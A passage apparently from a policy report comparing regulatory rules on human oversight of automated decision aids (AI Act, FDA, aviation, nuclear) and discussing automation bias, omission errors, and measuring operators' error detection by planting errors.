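| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Not specified | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Implied by the duty to enable monitoring | No | No, but two people must verify remote biometric matches |
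| EDPS report | Recommended, with doubts | Recommended | General advice on clarity | No, but recommends audits of reliance |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Yes | Yes | Most relevant information first | No, though some developers may need usability tests |
| US airliner rules | Yes, especially the autopilot mode | Yes, to suit the task | Mode visible to each pilot | No set detection rate |
| US nuclear rules and guidance | Yes, especially the state of safety systems | Yes | Main safety readings on a console | No set detection rate, but simulator tests with crews |

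The developer of a prescribing aid could meet the FDA's condition even if few users checked the aid. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among the functions it can exempt. If a developer linked each alert to a reliable handbook, explained the aid's logic and showed the patient data it used, doctors could review the basis for every alert. But the students in the prescribing experiment had similar links, and they seldom opened the entry for the unsafe medicine when the aid missed the danger.

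That result would not by itself mean the aid fails the fourth criterion, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The criterion also covers the basis for recommendations that the software presents, but when an aid misses a dangerous medicine, it presents no alert, so there is no link to open. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes such omission errors, but a display designed for reviewing recommendations offers little protection against them.

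Regulators could ask developers to prove that operators catch errors, but this is difficult when the aid rarely makes any. Suppose a doctor receives 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. The doctor would see an error about every 20 working days, and an auditor would need about 600 working days to collect 30 errors. If the doctor caught 24 of those 30, the estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 90 per cent.

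Planting errors would be faster. The EDPS describes one such method, *Threat Image Projection*, in which software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that security screeners examine. Screeners learn at once whether they caught each threat. An aid could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it revealed them before anyone acted on them.

Planted errors would also change the behaviour they were meant to measure, as the early failure did in the second Berlin experiment. A short test with many planted errors could therefore make a display look safer than it would be in ordinary use. Planting a few errors over months of normal work would give a more realistic estimate and give operators a continuing reason to check.
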